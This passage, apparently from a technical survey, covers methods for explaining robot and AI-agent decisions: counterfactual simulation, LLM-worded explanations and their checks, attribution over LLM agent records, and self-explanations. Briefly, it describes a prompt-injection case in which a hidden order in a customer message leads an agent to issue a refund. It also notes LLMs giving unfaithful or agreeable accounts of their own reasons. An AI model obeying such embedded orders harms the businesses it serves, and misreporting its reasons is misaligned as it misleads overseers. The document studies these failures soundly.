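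Some of the random foils led to better plans. One cut a plan's duration from 256 to about 171 because the constraint happened to steer the planner away from a poor part of its search. In such cases the robot cannot defend its original plan well and should admit that the user's idea was better. A foil can also look worse than it should, because the planner can carry out the forced action and immediately undo it. The action then seems like a waste of time, even though a plan that made proper use of it might have done well.

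Krarup and colleagues note that their explanations cannot answer questions about the planning process. A longer alternative plan shows that the original was better, but not that the planner ever considered the alternative.

### Justifying a decision and reporting its cause

The delivery robot did not evaluate the alternative before turning back. Its rule compares a margin with 0.15, and does not include a probability of running flat or a value for a late parcel. The simulated runs justify the decision by showing that it was good, but the robot did not use them to make it.

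Suppose the company stations a porter nearby, so that a robot with a flat battery loses 10 points instead of 100. Going on in Case A now scores 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 10 = 7.6, which is more than 6, so an agent that chose by forecasts would go on. The delivery robot still turns back, because its inputs (door, battery and distance) have not changed.

"I turned back because I might have run flat" is therefore plausible but unfaithful. The robot can separate the cause from the justification by giving each its own sentence: "I turned back because I would have had 12% of my charge left and I need 15%. In simulation, going on left me stranded in 12 runs out of 100." If an engineer used similar simulations to choose the 15% reserve, those simulations help to explain why the robot has that rule. Someone would need to have recorded how the reserve was chosen, since neither the rule nor the event log includes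 this.

Forecasts of this kind can also make a faulty decision look well reasoned. If a programming error made the robot turn back on every fifth trip, and one of those trips happened to be risky, the simulation would still make turning back look justified. A search over the inputs, like the one in the behaviour tree, would be more likely to expose the error.

In some agents, the reward forecast causes the decision. A DQN agent, for example, estimates the expected reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Other learning agents, such as those trained with PPO, use reward estimates only during training, and a separate policy chooses their actions. Their forecasts help shape the policy but play no role in a particular decision.

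Even for a DQN agent, the explanation has to use the agent's own forecast. The outputs that Towers and colleagues add meet this condition because the agent sums them to make its choice. Ruggeri and colleagues treat the policy as a black box and learn the forecasts separately. These forecasts may well be more accurate than the agent's own, but that can make them worse at explaining its reasons. Suppose a robot estimates a 1% risk of its battery running flat and continues, expecting 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. An explainer that correctly estimates the risk at 12% would make this decision look senseless, and would not show that the robot continued because it underestimated the risk.

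In Case B, a forecast misses a cause, the battery, for a different reason. When the program forces the robot to go on, the robot stops at the closed door, so no run tests whether it had enough charge for the rest of the trip. To test that, the program would also have to open the door, which would change the circumstances as well as the action.

### CEMA: many worlds, one agent

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that explains the decisions of a self-driving car among other vehicles. CEMA rolls the traffic back to a point before the decision and simulates 100 ways events could have unfolded, drawing the other drivers' destinations and routes at random. The car takes the action in question in only some of these simulations, so its action and the other drivers' behaviour both vary at once.

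CEMA then looks for two kinds of cause. To find the car's purpose, it subtracts the average rewards in the worlds without the action from those in the worlds with it. To find the influence of other vehicles, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the action from features such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us", and ranks the features by their weights. In one scene, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. When asked why, CEMA answers, "It will decrease the time to goal." In response to a follow-up question, it adds that vehicle 1 will be slower.

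The causes CEMA selected matched experts' explanations in all four test scenarios. They still matched when Gyevnar and colleagues put 20 vehicles on the road, which gave CEMA 180 features to choose from, most of them irrelevant. In a survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best ones written by other participants. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant. When CEMA's explanations were not labelled, the gap was 0.22 points and significant. People's trust in self-driving cars also rose slightly after they read the explanations. The ratings suggest that the explanations were well worded, but the comparison with experts is better evidence that CEMA found the right causes, and it covers only four scenarios.

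CEMA's way of finding an action's purpose can mislead when it is applied to other agents. Suppose a program simulates the delivery robot with different battery levels and lets the robot's rule choose the action. The robot goes on only when it has plenty of charge, so those runs nearly all score +10, while the runs in which it turns back score +6. Turning back then appears to lose about 4 points, although forcing each action in Case A showed a gain of 9.2. Without forcing, the averages mix the effect of the action with the effect of the circumstances that led to it. This should matter less for the car in CEMA's tests, because its planner tries out manoeuvres against randomly drawn behaviour from the other vehicles. The planner also chooses manoeuvres by their simulated rewards, so a shorter travel time can be the actual reason for its choice.

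CEMA's statistical model, by contrast, suits the delivery robot well. It would show that a closed door and a low margin are both associated with turning back, and these are the conditions in the rule.

### AXIS: a language model that questions the simulator

CEMA samples its worlds at random. AXIS, which Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, present as a way to explain the actions of agents in a group, has an LLM choose which worlds to try. The LLM receives the user's question and a description of the traffic, and can send the simulator four commands:

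- *add* puts another vehicle on the road;
- *remove* takes one away;
- *whatif* makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre from a given time;
- *what* looks up what a vehicle was doing.

The simulator runs the command and returns the vehicles' movements and the rewards as text. The LLM drafts an explanation, can request another simulation, and writes a final version after at most ten rounds, usually about five. To explain a lane change, for example, it might first change the circumstances by removing the vehicle ahead and checking whether the car still changes lanes. It might then change the action by forcing the car to stay in its lane and measuring how much time it loses.

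Gyevnár and colleagues tried AXIS with five LLMs on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. In each case they compared it with the same LLM explaining the scene without a simulator. Another LLM, Claude 3.5, acted as the judge. It rated how well each explanation agreed with an expert's, from 1 to 5, and used the explanation to predict the car's goal and its next action:

| LLM | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goal predicted, alone → AXIS | Next action predicted, alone → AXIS |
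|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every LLM, but the prediction results were more mixed. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions correctly, which was better than it did with some of the explanations.

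The comparison also favours AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues used the explanation from the round the judge scored highest for correctness and preference, while the LLM on its own had a single attempt. This selection may explain part of the improvement in correctness, but probably not all of it, because explanations from individual rounds also often beat the baseline when averaged over all the LLMs. No people took part, and the judge sometimes marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances that a passenger would hardly need.

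AXIS did best when everyone drove sensibly. In scenes with an irrational driver, the LLMs treated all vehicles as obeying the rules and never simulated one breaking them. When a building hid a vehicle from view, they missed it or treated every other vehicle as hidden, even though their instructions mentioned that hidden vehicles might be present. The simulator runs only the queries that the LLM sends, so the explanation omits any cause that the LLM overlooks. Current LLMs are much more capable than the ones tested and might choose better queries.

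### When the simulator is wrong

Errors in the simulator affect all these methods. Some error comes from chance and shrinks with more runs. In Case A, 100 runs leave a standard error of about 3.6 points on the mean of −3.2, so the 9.2-point advantage of charging first is probably real. With ten runs, the robot's battery might never have run out, and going on would have looked perfect.

Running more simulations doesn't correct a biased simulator. If it underestimates battery use by 0.1% of the battery per metre, its estimate will be off by 4% after 40 metres, which is a third of the robot's margin. If the bias cut the number of breakdowns from 12 to 3, going on would score 6.7, more than charging first. The robot would then have to tell the person in the corridor that it had made the wrong decision, although neither the decision nor the real risk had changed.

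Small errors also build up when each simulated step starts from the result of the last. Ruggeri and colleagues avoid this by training a model to predict the outcome at each future step without simulating the steps in between. When Gyevnar and colleagues made CEMA's predictions of other drivers less certain, its ranking of causes hardly changed. But those drivers were simulated, so the test shows little about how CEMA would perform on real roads.

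For the delivery robot, comparing the forecasts with real trips can test their accuracy only when the margin is 15% or more. Below that, the robot always turns back, so its log contains no trips that show how often it would have run flat.

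## Using a language model to find or word the explanation

An LLM can read a robot's event log and try to work out why the robot did something, as an engineer often can. This is quick to set up because nobody has to build a causal model or a simulator first, but the LLM must both find the reason and put it into words. In a more cautious design, another program finds the reason and the LLM only rewrites it in better English.

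An LLM's mistakes are easier to catch when it only words the explanation than when it also has to find it. Suppose a program has established that the delivery robot turned back because the door was closed, and the LLM writes that the battery was low. A checker can compare that sentence with the reason the LLM received and reject it. If the LLM had to find the reason itself, the checker has no established reason to compare the sentence with. It can confirm from the log that the battery was at 32%, but not that the robot turned back because of it.

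### Reading the log

A robot's log contains far more messages than are useful for answering one question, so Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) use retrieval-augmented generation in *Explaining Autonomy*. Usually, this means that a program finds the stored messages closest in meaning to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the LLM answers from them. They tried this on a navigation test from the European Robotics League competition and had technical users rate the explanations in a questionnaire, which doesn't test faithfulness. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open software, lists public recordings of robot runs for testing the system, so the experiment could be repeated with a newer LLM.

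The search can miss the relevant message. "Why did you turn back?" is closer in meaning to "returning to charger" than to "door_state = 1", so the LLM may not receive the door reading.

Even a complete log may not be enough for an LLM to explain a decision correctly. In Case A, the log contains a battery charge of 32%, a distance of 40 metres and an open door, but the 15% reserve is only in the robot's code. An LLM might reasonably guess that the battery was low. It might also write that 32% was not enough to cover 40 metres, but that would be wrong because the rule expects the trip to use only 20%. In Case B, the log contains both a closed door and a low battery, but it doesn't show which check ended the computation unless the robot also logs its reasons.

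Scheltinga notes in *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that LLMs often fail to give consistently good answers about robot logs. To address this, Scheltinga trains a model further on the task.

### Summaries of a failure

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, give the LLM a summary instead of raw messages. Their program explains why a robot failed at a household task, in four steps:

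1. Turn camera images, sound and the state of the gripper into text, such as "pot is inside robot gripper" or "something drops".
2. Keep only the moments when something changed, a sound started or stopped, or the robot finished a subgoal.
3. Ask the LLM after each subgoal whether the robot achieved it.
4. At the first "no", give the LLM the events up to that moment and ask what caused the failure. If every answer is "yes", give it the plan and the final state and ask what was wrong with the plan.

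In one run, a robot tried to put a pot on the stove at 00:44 with nothing in its gripper. The events included the sound of something dropping at 00:36, and the LLM correctly explained that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

Liu and colleagues tested the program on 100 simulated failures and 30 failures of a real robot arm under a person's remote control. Human evaluators judged whether each explanation was correct and informative:

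| Version | Simulated, execution failed | Simulated, plan was wrong | Real, execution failed | Real, plan was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 88% | 84% | 69% | 79% |
| No subgoal checks | 47% | 61% | 44% | 71% |
| Only the end of each subgoal | 77% | 72% | 56% | 71% |
| Summary written by an LLM | 56% | 58% | 38% | 64% |
| No sound | not tested | not tested | 50% | 79% |

The summary matters a great deal. An LLM-written summary could leave out the cause of a failure. In one case, the LLM reported that the robot had failed to pick up an egg but not that the fridge was closed. The simulations also assumed perfect object recognition, which the real robot did not have. The tests on the real robot were small, so the gain from sound, from 50% to 69%, comes from only three cases.

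When a planner received the explanation, its new plan completed the task after 79% of simulated execution failures, compared with 42% without it. This is better evidence that the explanations were right, because persuasive but wrong ones would not have helped much.

These failures had causes that a camera or microphone could pick up, or that were visible in the plan, but the delivery robot's decision in Case A depends on a threshold that no sensor can detect. The questions are also leading, because if the LLM wrongly decides that the robot missed a subgoal, the next prompt asks it to explain a failure that did not happen.

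Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, which is now an old model. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a later system that narrates a robot's experience from key events. REFLECT is the paper's baseline for explaining failures, but it ran without sound because the robot had no microphone.

### Explaining or remembering

A newer test suggests that stronger models don't entirely remove the problem. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 to explain 91 failures of learned agents in two standard games. In Frozen Lake an agent crosses a grid with holes in it, and in Lunar Lander it must land a spacecraft. The LLMs received the last moves before each failure, with or without the game's full documentation.

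GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were correct much more often than Llama 3.2. Adding the documentation lowered the average score on all six measures, mostly because the answers became longer and followed the instructions less closely. Only Llama 3.2 became more correct with the documentation.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues then removed the name "Lunar Lander" from the prompt and reversed the order of the spacecraft's data. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, though no less helpful by the judge's scores, while DeepSeek-R1's became more correct. The drop in correctness suggests that two of the models had partly relied on what they already knew about the game. But the changes could also have lowered correctness by removing useful context, and the differences were modest. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own answers.

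An LLM also contains a lot of general information about delivery robots. Most delivery robots avoid crowds, so the LLM might give "the corridor was crowded" as the reason for a decision by a robot that doesn't avoid them.

### How much context a guide robot needs

The guide-robot study, *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, varied the information the LLM had about the robot's route. Twelve people held a handle on a four-legged robot as it led them down a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the others wore eye masks. Every few seconds, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, produced a comment of at most eight words.

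Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.30 out of 5 on average when the LLM's prompt contained only the detected obstacles. Adding the planned path raised this to 3.74, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A third version used four camera frames instead of one and spoke every two seconds instead of every three. Satisfaction fell to 3.26, significantly below the second version. The study can't show whether people disliked the added context or the higher frequency, because the third version changed both. Sighted participants complained about the frequency, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded.

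More context also made new errors possible. In the two versions with path data, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. But both participants who were blind or visually impaired said they trusted the robot because it sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing".

The prompt described a chair on the left and a path that bent to the right, but the planner had not reported that the chair caused the bend. If an LLM writes "Chair on left, moving right", the wording implies a connection that the LLM added. That connection will usually be correct in a hallway with few obstacles, but the robot might also be turning right because its destination is there.

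### Wording the path through a decision tree

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the LLM something closer to a reason for the agent's action. They first fit a decision tree to the agent's observed behaviour. The training data include situations that the tree itself gets into, so that its small errors don't build up. For each question, a program follows the tree from its root to the action and turns the conditions along the way into text. The LLM then writes the explanation from a prompt containing this text, a description of the task, an account of what a decision path is and some worked examples.

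For the delivery robot in Case B, the path could be just "door closed, therefore return".

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in a search-and-rescue task. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. In some situations both kinds would make the same move, so the move alone does not show which strategy the agent is following. GPT-4 identified the exploring agents' strategy in 90% of these situations when it had the decision path. When it had examples of the agent's past behaviour instead, or neither, it was never right, because it assumed that the agent would clear rubble first. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

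The path is limited because it covers only the current decision. When an agent was about to finish clearing rubble or rescuing a victim, GPT-4 correctly predicted its next action 40% of the time from the path-based explanation and 75% of the time when given examples of behaviour.

In a study with 29 people, the path-based explanations helped participants predict the agent's next action better than no explanation did, and about as well as a human expert's explanations did. But participants could not tell which explanations contained false statements, so users are a poor final check for errors. Some knowingly accepted explanations that did not fit the agent's strategy, because they would have been valid for another agent.

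The LLM in this method words the explanation, but it can also infer a goal that does not appear in the surrogate tree. If a path checks only for unexplored rooms, the LLM may conclude that the agent's goal is to explore. This inference may be wrong even where the tree matches the agent.

When users ask follow-up questions, an LLM that was only meant to word the explanation can end up having to find one. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version in which users could ask what would have happened if something had been different. In a trial with five people, participants found the chat helpful mainly when the agent behaved unexpectedly. But if someone asks the delivery robot, "What if the door had been open?", the path "door closed, therefore return" doesn't contain the answer. An LLM will probably say that the robot would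 have gone on, which is false in Case B. The system should run the policy, or at least the tree, with the door open and give the result to the LLM.

The explanations in the 2025 tests came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, which are now old models. Current models may well infer more from raw behaviour, but they would still need information about what the agent does.

### Wording facts from an ontology

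In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) leave less for the LLM to infer. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations, with rules that let a program derive new facts. Their ontology describes how a robot arm and a person inspected a tray of 12 computer drives together.

A program first calculates how long each run took, how many inspections it needed and how often the robot was unsure. For each of these properties, it then finds the narrowest range that covers at least 68% of the runs, which means 13 out of 18. A run is typical if all three values lie within these ranges. The program stores these facts, derives comparisons such as "cheaper" and "faster", and retrieves everything that distinguishes two runs. Finally, an LLM receives the resulting text with instructions to make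 it shorter and easier to understand while keeping its meaning.

The retrieved text needs rewording because it contains sentences like "'Plan X' has makespan 'Plan X makespan'", where makespan means total duration. In the published example, the LLM reduced the text to a few sentences and kept every number: 28.20 versus 40.35 units of time, 12 versus 18 tasks, and costs of 0 versus 3.

Over all 153 pairs of runs, the average length of the most detailed texts fell from 1,789 words to 132, and a standard readability score rose from 48 to 85. One explanation was a bad failure, with 941 words and a readability score of −147. Producing an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, too long for a comfortable conversation.

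Whether the meaning survived is less certain. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured this by comparing how often each word appeared before and after, and got an average similarity of 0.79 for the most detailed texts. But this measure would rate "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" as identical, because they contain the same words. The researchers did no user study, and their LLM was gpt-oss:20b, which is small enough to run on one graphics card. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the measure would still miss a reversal.

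The explanations also compare plans without explaining why the robot chose one over another. Plan X may have been faster even if the robot never considered speed.

### False statements in a rewritten explanation

Tests confirm that newer LLMs can still introduce errors when they word a known result. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, turn Shapley-based scores into explanations of adverse decisions about loans, jobs and education. Some LLMs made plausible but false statements when certain input values appeared. Those values were more common in some social groups, whose members therefore received less faithful explanations. Using a more faithful model removed this difference.

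The LLMs also gave some groups less explanation, or described them more negatively, when the prompt included attributes such as sex or race that the decision model had not used. Leaving these attributes out mostly solved the problem. An engineer can likewise keep crowd readings out of the delivery robot's prompt.

Five kinds of error are worth looking for:

| Error | Example for the delivery robot | Check |
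|---|---|---|
| Invented variable | "My wheel sensor failed", when it has no such sensor | Allow only names from the log |
| Wrong value | "My battery was at 23%" | Let a program insert the numbers |
| Added cause | In Case B, "The door was closed and my battery was low", when the input gave only the door | Extract every reason and compare it with the input |
| Dropped hedge | "Going on would have left me stranded", when this happened in 12 of 100 simulated runs | Require the frequency in the text |
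| "Contributed" becomes "caused" | In Case B, "With the door open, I would have gone on", based on the door's Shapley score | Compare the type of claim, and rerun the policy |

Restricting which variable names the small LLMs could use in the behaviour-tree test would have stopped them from citing variables that did not exist. It would not prevent the added cause in Case B, where the battery is a real variable and was low. Catching that error requires comparing the explanation with the reason the LLM was supposed to put into words.

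*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) uses one LLM to write an explanation from log extracts and another to shorten it for users who already know part of it. The second LLM is instructed to adapt the text "without changing its core idea". In simulated conversations, this two-stage design shortened explanations only when the user had relevant knowledge, as intended. Separating the stages also keeps the original explanation available for checking whether the second LLM might have changed the meaning despite its instructions.

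### Parsing the text back

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates such a comparison for texts based on Shapley scores. One LLM writes the text, and another extracts each input's rank, the direction of its influence and its value. An ordinary program compares these with the original scores and reports any mismatch, and the first LLM revises the text. The extraction method comes from *How good is my story?* (2024), which also extracts the assumptions an LLM has added.

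One text about a student contained all three kinds of mismatch. It gave the value for going out as 5 instead of 4, reversed the effect of weekend drinking, and swapped the order of two inputs. He and Martens tested five LLMs, including GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, reducing the number of texts that differed from the scores by 90% in three rounds. A text that matches the scores can still mislead in the ways that Shapley scores do.

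The same check works for counterfactuals if the program extracts the fact, the reason, the change and the foil. In Case A, suppose the input is, "I returned because my battery was at 32%. At 36%, I would have gone on." The LLM rewrites it as, "I came back because I only had 32% of my battery left. With 36%, I would have delivered your parcel."

| | Input | Extracted from the new text | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
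| Fact | returned | returned | yes |
| Reason | battery at 32% | battery at 32% | yes |
| Change | battery at 36% | battery at 36% | yes |
| Foil | go on | deliver the parcel | no |

The new text reads better and has both numbers right, but it overstates what would have happened. With 36%, the margin would have been 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16, so the robot would have gone on, but its battery could still have run out on the way. The program returns the text with the mismatch marked, and the LLM changes the ending to "I would have kept going", which passes.

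Checking four fields does not catch every error. "I needed at least 36% to keep going" would match in every row, but it is false because the robot would also have kept going with 32% if the distance had been 30 metres. An engineer could add a field for whether the change was sufficient or necessary, but each new field makes extraction a little harder, and the extracting LLM can make mistakes. A false alarm does little harm if the robot falls back on its template after two or three failed attempts, but a missed error reaches the listener. Planting known errors in correct texts, such as changing 32% to 23%, would show how many the checker misses.

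Even when the LLM finds the reason itself, a program can check the explanation by comparing its names and values with the log, then changing the supposed cause and rerunning the policy. In Case A, the robot continues if the battery is raised to 36%, which supports an explanation that gives the battery level as the reason. In Case B, the program would also have to try changing two things at once, or it would wrongly reject "I returned because the door was closed".

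## Explaining agents that are themselves language models

In the examples so far, an engineer could name the policy's inputs, such as the door, the battery and the distance. But many agents in 2026 are LLMs that call tools, which are functions that look something up or carry out an action. Such an agent's input is one long text containing its instructions, saved notes, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. Its output is also text, and a program executes part of it as the next call. Unlike a rule or a planner, an LLM agent can answer questions about itself.

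Suppose that the company replaces the delivery robot's rule with an LLM, and that the robot again turns back in Case A. Its record might contain the following:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Keep 15% of your charge in reserve. Each metre uses 0.5%. |
| Note in memory | On Tuesday a robot ran flat in this corridor. |
| Request | Take parcel 118 to room 12. |
| Status reading | Battery 32%, distance 40 m, door open, charger 2 free |
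| Action | Return to charger 2 |

The agent would also have turned back under the old rule, but now no code shows why it did. The reserve instruction or the note may have caused the return.

### Templates over the record of tool calls

A template can still report what happened: "I read my status, which showed 32% charge, 40 metres to go and an open door. Then I returned to charger 2." This is accurate whichever LLM the company uses, but it doesn't give a reason. The explainer could calculate the margin of 12% and add "because I keep 15% in reserve", but the LLM may never have done that calculation.

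Templates need records in a predictable format, but agent frameworks use different formats. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) calls for one common format for instructions, reasoning, tool calls, observations and memory. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues propose a standard record, the Minimal Explanation Packet, meant to serve several kinds of transparency.

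Even with a good record, one tool call can need several explanations. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a booking. The choice to cancel depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. The delivery robot's choice of charger is easy to trace, because only the status reading mentions charger 2. A template can safely say, "I chose charger 2 because it was free." The robot's choice to return at all is harder to trace, because two passages could explain it.

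Liu and colleagues collected 1,396 such questions, covering which policy was behind an action, where a value came from, how a failure spread and where unsafe behaviour originated. On 1,041 test questions about GPT-4.1 agents, their system named the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model they tried. The correct answers describe what the visible record supports, which the researchers distinguish from what caused the action inside the model.

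### Importance scores for passages

Passages of the record can take the place of inputs in a feature-importance method. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, show the record to the model one piece at a time. After each piece, a program calculates the probability of the action that the agent eventually took. The score of piece i is

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁),

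where a is the action and C₁, C₂ and so on are the pieces.

Suppose the probability of returning is 5% after the instructions, 20% after the note, still 20% after the request and 80% after the status reading. The note and the reading each make the return four times as likely, so both score log 4, or about 1.39, although the note added 15 percentage points and the reading added 60. The reserve instruction gets no credit for the reading's effect, even if the reading mattered only because of that instruction.

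The program then scores each sentence in the most important pieces. It measures how far the action's log probability falls when the sentence is removed, and how close the sentence alone comes to producing the action. In one example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund instead of an update. The scores trace the refund to a memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. A search for errors would have found nothing, because every call had succeeded.

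Qian and colleagues tested the method on only eight records, all from Llama-3.1-70B. In 94% of cases, the sentence it ranked highest was one that all five annotators had marked as a likely influence, compared with 81% for a method that only removed sentences. But the annotators could judge only whether a sentence looked like a reason, so the test partly measures plausibility.

The method also needs the model's probability for a given action, which companies that sell access to LLMs may not provide. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating importance scores with separate models of two to three billion parameters. Like a surrogate tree, these models did not choose the action they are used to explain.

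### Editing the record and running the agent again

An engineer can also change a passage and run the agent again, which doesn't require any probabilities. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so each version needs many runs. For the delivery robot, the results might be:

| Change to the record | Returns in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Note about Tuesday removed | 30 |
| Reserve instruction removed | 75 |
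| Battery reading raised to 60% | 10 |

The note and the battery reading clearly mattered, but the small difference for the reserve instruction could easily be due to chance. The robot could say, "I returned because my battery was at 32% and I had a note about a robot running out of power here. Without the note, I returned in 30 of 100 reruns instead of 80."

An edit may have an effect unrelated to its meaning. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even a change in spacing or punctuation can alter an LLM's answer. It is therefore worth trying several wordings of each edit, and removing an irrelevant passage for comparison.

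*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses reruns to find the step that caused a failure. In the main example, a customer's message contains a hidden order to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. A template based on the tool calls would point to the step that issued the refund, but the agent had already decided on the refund one step earlier.

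To find that step, the program returns to each step in turn, has the agent choose again and lets it continue to the end. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so an irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by more than chance. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, the program can divide the responsibility between them with Shapley values. In an artificial process with two equally responsible steps, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45, a total of 0.89 compared with the correct 0.91.

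Shah checked the method on artificial processes and demonstrated it with simulated tools. With real tools, every rerun could issue another refund. Random variation is also difficult to remove. *TRACER* (2026), which concerns how much of each tool's output an agent should keep, restarts the agent from a saved state and gives the original and altered runs the same random seeds. Random variation is harder to remove this way when an edit soon leads the two runs to produce different texts.

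### Counterfactuals at the level of meaning

Reruns show what an agent tends to do in changed circumstances. A stricter counterfactual also takes into account what the agent did this time. For LLMs, the obvious way to do this works on tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one after another. The model's choice of a token is equivalent to picking the v with the highest value of

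λᵥ + Uᵥ,

where λᵥ is the model's score for token v and Uᵥ is random noise. A word-level counterfactual works out what noise could have led to the observed tokens, then keeps that noise and changes the prompt. This makes the observed tokens more likely in the new situation, whatever they mean there.

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) explain why the word-level method is a poor fit for actions. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. Someone asks what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. The word-level method favours "2" again, although the agent had been cautious with the bear.

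Their own method works with a category that keeps its meaning in both scenes, such as "cautious" or "courageous". It has three steps:

1. Put the observed action into a category, and work out what random factors could have led to that category.
2. Keep those factors and calculate the probability of each category in the new scene.
3. Convert the categories back into actions, using the model's own probabilities for the new scene.

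For a category y′, the third step gives action a′ in scene s′ the probability

P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | s′, a′) · P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′).

Suppose the model would choose the three options in the jungle with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only option 2 is courageous. If the second step gives "cautious" with certainty, option 1 gets 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, option 3 gets 0.6 and option 2 gets zero.

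The method needs only samples from the LLM, but a person has to choose the categories or have another LLM find them. If the categories are "cautious" and "courageous", the delivery robot's return in Case A suggests that it is more likely to act carefully in front of a crowded lift. If they are "follows instructions" and "ignores instructions", the same return suggests that the robot is more likely to do whatever its instructions say about lifts.

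Pona and colleagues measured the results on text generation. They altered GPT-2 XL so that it wrote short biographies of women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the word-level one. When they changed one token in the prompt for a Reddit comment written by Llama-3.2-1B, the most likely emotion changed in 5% of cases with their method and 37% with the word-level one. These figures show that the method preserves the chosen category, as intended, but not that an agent would have acted that way. Their only examples with agents are individual scenes from text games, played by a model with one billion parameters.

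### Asking the agent itself

The agent itself is the easiest explainer to add. The interface sends it the question and its own record, and it returns a text, as any other explainer does. In Case A, its answer might be, "The trip would have left me with 12% of my charge, and I have to keep 15%." The arithmetic is right, and the agent did have that instruction. But in the reruns, removing the instruction hardly changed the robot's behaviour, and the answer omits the note, which had a large effect on that behaviour.

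Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt an LLM's explanations of its own decisions. An LLM generates an explanation the same way as any other output, without access to information about how it produced the decision. Asking for an explanation can also influence the decision. And LLMs tend to agree with people, so an explanation may match what the listener already believes.

On this view, a self-explanation is just another output of the model, so it can be right or wrong. If an explanation implies that the robot would have continued with a fuller battery, an engineer can raise the battery reading and see whether it does. Researchers have tested many self-explanations this way and have trained models to give better ones. Their tests, described below, used classification and question answering, so the results may not apply to agents that make long series of tool calls.

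### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave seven LLMs two to four facts about a person or a house. Each model had to judge whether the person earned over $50,000, whether the person had heart disease, or whether the house cost over $1.5 million. It then had to change the facts so that it would have given the opposite answer. The researchers had already collected each model's answers for every combination of facts, so they knew the smallest change that would have worked.

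Without further instructions, the models usually gave valid counterfactuals, but the changes were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but when it had to change a house to make it expensive enough, 46% of its answers described the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The delivery robot could similarly give the true but almost useless explanation that it would have gone on with a full battery and one metre to go.

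When asked for the smallest possible change, the models made many changes on the income task that were too small to alter the answer, and average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across the three tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time with this request, compared with 3% without it.

A likely reason for the failures is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly did so in 30 reasoning texts, and instructing it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failures, since o3 and the two DeepSeek-R1 models could compare distances almost perfectly. Inconsistency doesn't fully explain them either, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals on the income task remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the original question.

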